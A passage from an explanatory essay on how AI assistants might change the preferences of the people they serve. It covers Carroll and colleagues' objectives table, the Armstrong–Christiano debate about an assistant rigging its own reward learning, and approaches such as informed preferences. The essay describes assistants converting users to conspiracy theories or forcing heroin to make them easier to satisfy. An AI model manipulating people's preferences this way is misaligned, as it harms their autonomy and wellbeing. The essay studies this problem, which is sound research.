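| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

An assistant that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar objective. They also prove that, in a simple class of cases where a change is permanent, this objective always favours changing the person if the new preferences are easier to satisfy and the assistant plans far enough ahead. This is because the loss from changing the person is temporary, while the gain continues.

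The same numbers can describe a case where influence seems helpful. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once nudged, she has more energy and is glad of it. Many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone, but might want it to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the rewards and transitions can't do both, because they are identical in the two cases.

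Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows what each recommends when Bob starts with his original views and Diana starts tired. Each plan covers at least three steps, except under the one-step objective.

| Objective | Preferences used to evaluate each step | Bob and Diana | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Influence | Favours making people easier to please |
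| Final | Those the person ends up with | Influence | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Do nothing | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the assistant | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each step, but the assistant must not alter how they change | Do nothing | Blocks help that works by changing what people want |
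| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Do nothing | One objection can block a change |

ParetoUD allows a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among those plans, it picks one that no other beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the sofa. It could also block a therapist or teacher whose purpose is partly to change what people want.

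Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't remove an assistant's incentive to influence them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him writing, even though each step has a reward of −10 by his new preferences. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant with the same objective will keep him one, even if he later has doubts.

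Later work has tried to say which changes should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. The system has reason to follow people's later decisions if those decisions reflect well-formed preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalising an assistant doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant may still treat the user's current preferences as fixed.

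Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose governing how preferences change. They want AI systems to support changes that people endorse on reflection, and to limit manipulation. This might let the trainer nudge Diana, but endorsement has to mean more than being glad afterwards, because the converted Bob is glad too.

### Can an uncertain assistant manipulate what it learns?

In an *assistance game*, a person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. Cooperative IRL, which included the example of paperclips and staples, is a simple kind of assistance game. Earlier studies used about ten or fewer possible reward functions, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰.

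In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) argued that an assistant whose goal is to maximise whatever reward function it infers could manipulate its own learning. It could push the person into confirming a reward function that is easy to maximise.

A commenter called jessicata replied with an example. An assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Giving it to them is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't. The person will then say whether they like it, and the assistant assumes they will be right 80% of the time. It expects them to say yes with probability

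0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

A yes would raise its belief that they like heroin to 0.73, and a no would lower it to 0.14. On average, its belief would stay at 0.44 × 0.73 + 0.56 × 0.14, or 0.40, so the assistant can't expect to shift its own belief in a chosen direction. It values giving the heroin at 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so it doesn't give it.

Manipulation would look worthwhile to the assistant if it used two inconsistent models. Suppose one correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it, but the answer is still 80% reliable under the other. Giving the heroin would then be certain to raise the assistant's belief that the person likes it to 0.73, and would seem to be worth 0.73 × 5 − 0.27 × 5, or 2.3.

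Paul Christiano replied that this would be a strange way to build an assistant. Normally, a single model would treat what people say as a result of preferences that were fixed before the assistant did anything. The assistant would then have no reason to make someone say yes, because either it knows it can and won't take the yes as evidence, or it doesn't know it can.

Armstrong answered that a single model can still go wrong if it assumes people are perfectly rational. For example, people might refuse heroin when asked beforehand but want more once they have had it. The assistant has to find one reward function that makes both responses rational, and might conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. It would then force heroin on them, even though it had not tricked itself.

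This is a problem of misreading people, and Christiano accepted that it is serious. Rohin Shah drew a similar distinction in response to Armstrong's later essay, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He said that an assistant that plays the game optimally won't rig its learning, but it can still behave badly if its prior or its assumptions about people are wrong.

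Christiano's defence depends on the person's preferences being fixed. Suppose that heroin itself changes them, so that 90% of people like it once they have had it. The assistant can then correctly predict that giving heroin will raise the probability that the person likes it from 0.4 to 0.9. Giving heroin is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 by the person's preferences afterwards, but still −1 by their preferences beforehand. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which of these two valuations the assistant should use.

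Hadfield-Menell said on the AI risk podcast AXRP that the real-world version of the game involves many people and rewards that change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows the person's preferences to change in every round. Its learning methods for the person and the assistant earn, on average over many rounds, at least about 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

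They measure success by adding up each round's reward according to the person's preferences in that round. The same objective led to Bob's conversion, but here it creates no incentive to change the person because the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

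Armstrong's later essay compares heroin with strawberries. Someone might feel sick at the thought of strawberries but come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an assistant argue for trying strawberries, but would not let it force heroin on anyone. Both actions would turn a dislike into a liking, so an assistant that treats them differently needs a view about which changes are good or which ways of causing them are acceptable.

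### Four ways to choose

A helper could follow a person's current wishes. If the woman in the corridor decides to go to the café, her friend drives to the café. This respects her right to change her mind, and doesn't require the friend to know what is best for her. But people sometimes ask for help resisting their later wishes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant always follows her current wishes, she can't use it to keep a resolution.

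The more serious problem is that a helper can influence someone's wishes and then claim to be following them. Once converted, for example, Bob does ask for more conspiracy theories. Deferring to a person protects their choices only if something else limits how the helper shapes those choices.

A second approach is to serve what the person would want if they were better informed and had thought it over. This seems right when someone changes goals because of a mistake. If the woman turns back because she wrongly believes the trains have stopped, she would presumably want her friend to correct her. It may also be right for the man outside the doughnut shop, if he would agree on reflection that he should have gone to the café.

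Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that informed preferences can be a good target when people change because they have learned something. They point out that people also change through drift, by choice, or by taking up a new way of life. Someone might reject a way of life before taking it up and endorse it afterwards, without being better informed at either time. They would then reach different conclusions on reflection before and after the change. Even when they would reach the same conclusion, a helper has to guess what that would be under conditions that never arise, and may mistake its own opinion for theirs.

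Asking people to reflect isn't a neutral test either, because the way a helper words the question can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when researchers described its results in terms of survival instead of deaths, although the probabilities were the same.

A third approach gives weight to a person's preferences at every stage of life, so that harm to their future self counts against what their present self wants. It would count Derek's misery as a poet as well as his ambition to become one. To add these up, the helper needs a common scale for rewards under different goals, and behaviour doesn't provide one. If original Bob rated his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −1,000 instead of −100, converting him would be worth −800 over three steps instead of 100. Carroll and colleagues note that if each version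 of Bob could choose his numbers strategically, the two would keep making them more extreme without limit.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that nobody knows how much weight past, present and future selves should get, and that dividing a life into separate selves ignores what makes them one person. When the woman buys a train ticket for Saturday, she is buying it for herself.

They propose that an AI assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on, rather than treat preferences as the target. Preferences, they argue, come from people's values and reasons. A good assistant in their sense admits when it is unsure what someone wants. It helps people make informed decisions without pretending to know which option is best when the options can't be compared. It lets their values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help them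 harm others.

This approach can treat Bob and Diana differently, because its standards can cover both how an assistant changes someone and how satisfied they are afterwards. For example, people might agree that a trainer may nudge Diana if she signed up for nudges and can turn them off. But the approach depends on knowing which ways of changing people's values are acceptable, and people disagree about this in the hard cases. Someone who thinks nudging a tired Diana is disrespectful won't accept that a good assistant would do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they can't give a definitive set of standards, and that society will have to decide on one.

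In everyday cases, a helper often doesn't have to choose between these approaches. If the woman heads for the café just before the last train leaves, her friend can tell her about the train and then drive her wherever she asks.
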